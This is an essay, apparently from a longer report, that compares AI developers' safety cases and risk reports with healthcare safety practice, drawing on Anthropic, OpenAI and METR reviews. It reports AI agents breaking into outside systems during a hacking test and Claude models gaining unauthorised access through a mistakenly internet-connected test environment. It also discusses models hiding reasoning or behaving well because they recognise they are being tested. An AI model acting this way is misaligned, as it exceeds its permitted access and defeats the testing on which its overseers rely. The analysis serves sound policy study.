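Support for the idea spread quickly. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites a statement from leading scientists who met in Venice and work by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to that template to examine how much confidence to place in such an argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

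Part of the justification comes from the research behind the healthcare trials. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the passages that introduce safety cases in both 2024 papers. Clymer and colleagues describe a method "used in six industries in the UK" and cite the 2016 review by Sujan and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues cite the same review and the Health Foundation's 2012 report. The review is good evidence that industries use safety cases, but not that safety cases work.

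### What the developers have published

As of January 2025, no frontier developer had published a safety case, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*. Anthropic's risk reports are now the closest equivalent. The first was a pilot report on the state of risk in the summer of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted text and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. However, it thought Opus 4 could in theory do some misaligned reasoning by "instinct" that the tests would not reveal (METR, 2025).

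Anthropic's safety policy now commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. It addresses sabotage by a model, automated research, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons risk. It covers all the company's models, whereas an ordinary safety case covers one product in one setting.

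OpenAI has published safety assessments of particular models but does not claim to have a full safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

The clearest change of plan came shortly before that, after some of OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It also delayed a new model, Astra, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, meaning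 it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. By then the company judged its own safeguards good enough for release, and it published its *Safety overview* with the launch.

| Document | Developer's conclusion | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Low risk of catastrophic sabotage | Anthropic had already released them |
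| Anthropic's report, February 2026 | Four risks, rated from "very low" to "low" | Claude Opus 4.6 was already in use inside and outside the company |
| OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, September 2026 | Safeguards sufficient for release | OpenAI delayed Astra, then released it |

OpenAI's delay was a real decision, but an incident and concern about the model's hacking ability, not a safety case, led to it. The penicillamine alert in the NHS came about in much the same way.

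Anthropic also has a more capable model, "Model 2", which it disclosed in its August 2026 risk report and does not plan to release. The risk report may not be the reason for that decision, because Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company also uses Model 2 heavily for its own work.

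### One inability argument in detail

Anthropic's February report contains a fairly short inability argument about automated research. The fear is that a model able to do research on its own could speed up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or people lose control of AI. The table breaks the argument into the usual parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research is very low |
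| Sub-claim | The model is not close to fully automating research in any key field |
| Argument | Without full automation, the risk is low for now. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it serves as an early indicator for other fields |
| Evidence 1 | On 45 hard software problems, the model solved 21.24 on average |
| Evidence 2 | In one set of internal research tests, it reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks |
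| Evidence 3 | In a second set it scored 0.613. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the limit for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Evidence 4 | Anthropic reported that, in a survey of 16 technical staff, none thought the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools |
| Evidence 5 | Progress over the past year seemed steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in this estimate |

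The second and third items no longer support the sub-claim, because one set of tests had become too easy for the model and the model had exceeded the limit in the other. The sub-claim now depends mostly on the survey.

METR examined this argument from March to May 2026. It agreed with the top claim but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The lowest answer that staff could choose in the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand.

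Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four revised their answers or explained that they had meant something else. The fifth never directly answered the question, so the statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the staff but noted that staff might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

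The survey is weak evidence, but the weakest step is probably the inference that the risk is low because Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research. METR accepted that the model could not do this, but was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low. Research could speed up enormously without full automation if a model did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. The survey provides some evidence of such a speed-up, because the staff's median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. But METR doubts that people can judge such effects well, which is a reason to distrust both this estimate and the survey's more reassuring result.

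METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It also noted that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field. Those months of use are sensible evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer can't have such evidence before a release, when Buhl and colleagues wanted the safety case to inform the decision.

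### Lessons that AI researchers draw from other industries

Feakins and colleagues work at York, and Habli also co-wrote several of the healthcare studies, so they have a professional interest in the older methods. Their main complaint is that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. They think most proposals concern release, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it found nothing too alarming. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the safety argument. An AI developer would similarly have to explain what it did about dangerous knowledge in the training data, and who considered the risks of a new design before anyone built it.

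OpenAI has since moved some way towards this with its proposals for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

Feakins and colleagues also find that some AI safety cases lack the arguments they are supposed to consist of. One published template claims that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, then lists evidence without any reasoning to connect it to the claim.

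Their suggestion about acceptable risk is less convincing. They point out that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, its severity in a risk score would be practically infinite. They propose using the ALARP test instead, under which a developer could release the model once further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of reducing its probability, and no precaution could ever cost more than it was worth. ALARP can work only if the harm is first given a finite value.

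Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, think the older methods need more change. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases depend on a specification and on fairly predictable behaviour. But developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They also often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than an existing system or person. The paper offers templates for such arguments and a plan for regulators or accredited reviewers to check them and keep the approved versions in a registry. It illustrates the approach with software that assesses government tenders. A better template would have made Anthropic's missing step easier to see, but would not have supplied the evidence.

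### How far the healthcare evidence carries over

None of these researchers compares AI developers with hospitals in any detail, so the comparisons below are inferences from the healthcare evidence, except where a source makes the point itself.

The prostate cancer safety case covered one product, one task and one hospital, yet it still lacked much of the evidence it needed. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and the hospital teams in Safer Clinical Systems struggled to draw one around even a single clinical pathway. An inability argument partly avoids this problem by narrowing the hazard instead of the use. Developers can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with extra safeguards and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. The company could write a more specific safety case for the vetted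 users because it knows who they are.

**Known and unforeseen hazards.** NHS England and the FDA had reports of real incidents to learn from, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so developers have to imagine how one might happen. Anthropic's August report considers eight routes by which a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, could cause a disaster. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary by an AI blogger, objects that ruling out eight imagined routes does not rule out the rest. Once a company has worked through its own list, the list is no longer a fair test of how the company would handle a hazard it had not foreseen.

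Smaller incidents are starting to provide some experience. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. According to Mowshowitz, models had internet access in this way 141,006 times before a review found the problem. If each run had the same 3 in 141,006 chance of an intrusion, a trial of 10,000 runs would have had about an 81% chance of producing none. A short safety test can therefore easily miss behaviour that will occur in wide use. If developers reported such events consistently, reviewers could check safety claims against them, as the FDA does for pumps.

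In England, the supplier of health software and the hospital that uses it each write a safety case, because the supplier can't know how each hospital will configure the software. The same division would be useful for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, for example, admits that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about its own use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) suggests separate claims for the supplier of a component, the manufacturer of the machine and the company that operates it. Each company lists the assumptions its claim depends on, and the next company checks them. In the paper's example, an infrared camera detects workers only if their clothing lets enough heat through, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear.

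For an AI scribe, these three would be the model's developer, the company that sells the scribe and the GP practice. The English experience suggests that the practice would be the weakest of the three, since it is unlikely to have anyone who can question an AI developer's assumptions.

Unlike hospital software, a general-purpose model may pose a risk to its developer before it has any customers. A model that writes its developer's code, for example, could do damage without ever going on sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, therefore recommends a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

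**Safety cases for AI models need frequent updates.** METR took about nine weeks from the start of its official review to publication. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply, so the company had to issue a separate risk update in April. Companies can save time by arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. For example, Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as a very low alignment risk.

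When a developer compares a new model with an older one, both may have the same fault, as with the FDA's comparisons between pumps. Three weeks after the Opus 5 document, Anthropic raised its general estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A developer that relies on such comparisons needs to recheck them whenever it changes an earlier verdict. NHS hospitals struggle to do this even for ordinary upgrades.

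METR's staff were better equipped to judge the argument than Care Quality Commission inspectors are to judge a hospital's, but METR lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research is an early indicator for biology or cybersecurity. It also did not review the sections on weapons.

The review's independence also had limits. Anthropic chose which internal material to share and could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR wants to end such vetoes in future. Mowshowitz notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

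*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names METR and three other organisations whose staff will work inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This closer access seems promising, given what the FDA achieved by inspecting pump factories. Someone on site is also more likely to notice when a document describes a protection that isn't there, as the Nimrod safety case did.

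Anthropic may have made a similar mistake. Its February report listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons. In August the company disclosed that those filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were probably already off for these exchanges when Anthropic wrote the February report, and an outsider who read only the report could not have known.

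The FDA can keep an infusion pump off the market, but an English NHS trust mostly approves its own software, and AI developers have so far approved their own releases in a similar way. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published policies of twelve developers and finds many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. The median score was about 18%. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that these policies sometimes lack numerical limits, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. It also urges Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that the company had weakened.

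Mowshowitz expects a company to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act on a model that looks dangerous even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But if he is right, those decisions depend more on the judgement of the people in charge than on the written argument, as decisions did in the hospitals.

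The standard they apply is also looser than ALARP. Anthropic concludes that its continued work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business lets it do useful things. Under ALARP, passing such a test would not be enough, and a regulator could disagree with the result.

### Clearer reasoning or false confidence?

Supporters can point to what outsiders have learned from these documents. METR could identify the faults in the survey only because Anthropic had stated what the survey was supposed to prove. METR (2026) then published a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct its account in response. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. This evidence is better than most of the evidence from NHS software, where few people outside an organisation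 see its safety case. But the known effect of METR's review was on the wording of a report, and the model was already on sale.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues quote his concern that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse. Leveson had earlier given a similar warning about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to paperwork written at the end. They are right about the method, but the healthcare evidence suggests that many organisations produce that kind of paperwork.

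The science is also immature, which makes this worse. An engineer can measure the flow rate of each new pump in the same way, but Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The August argument about misalignment also relies heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning that leaves no visible trace. Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model with such capabilities might also behave well because it recognised that it was being tested, so good results are weaker evidence than they look. To allow for this uncertainty, Anthropic rated the overall risk one level higher than its individual claims implied.

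AI developers could follow Sujan and colleagues' advice to hospitals and begin with an account of known risks instead of a claim of safety. In that form, Anthropic's February report would have omitted the words "very low". It would have stated that the model had passed one limit and become too capable for another set of tests to measure, that 15 of the 16 employees surveyed put the chance that it would soon replace a junior researcher below 50%, and that nobody had yet shown how much it might speed up research.
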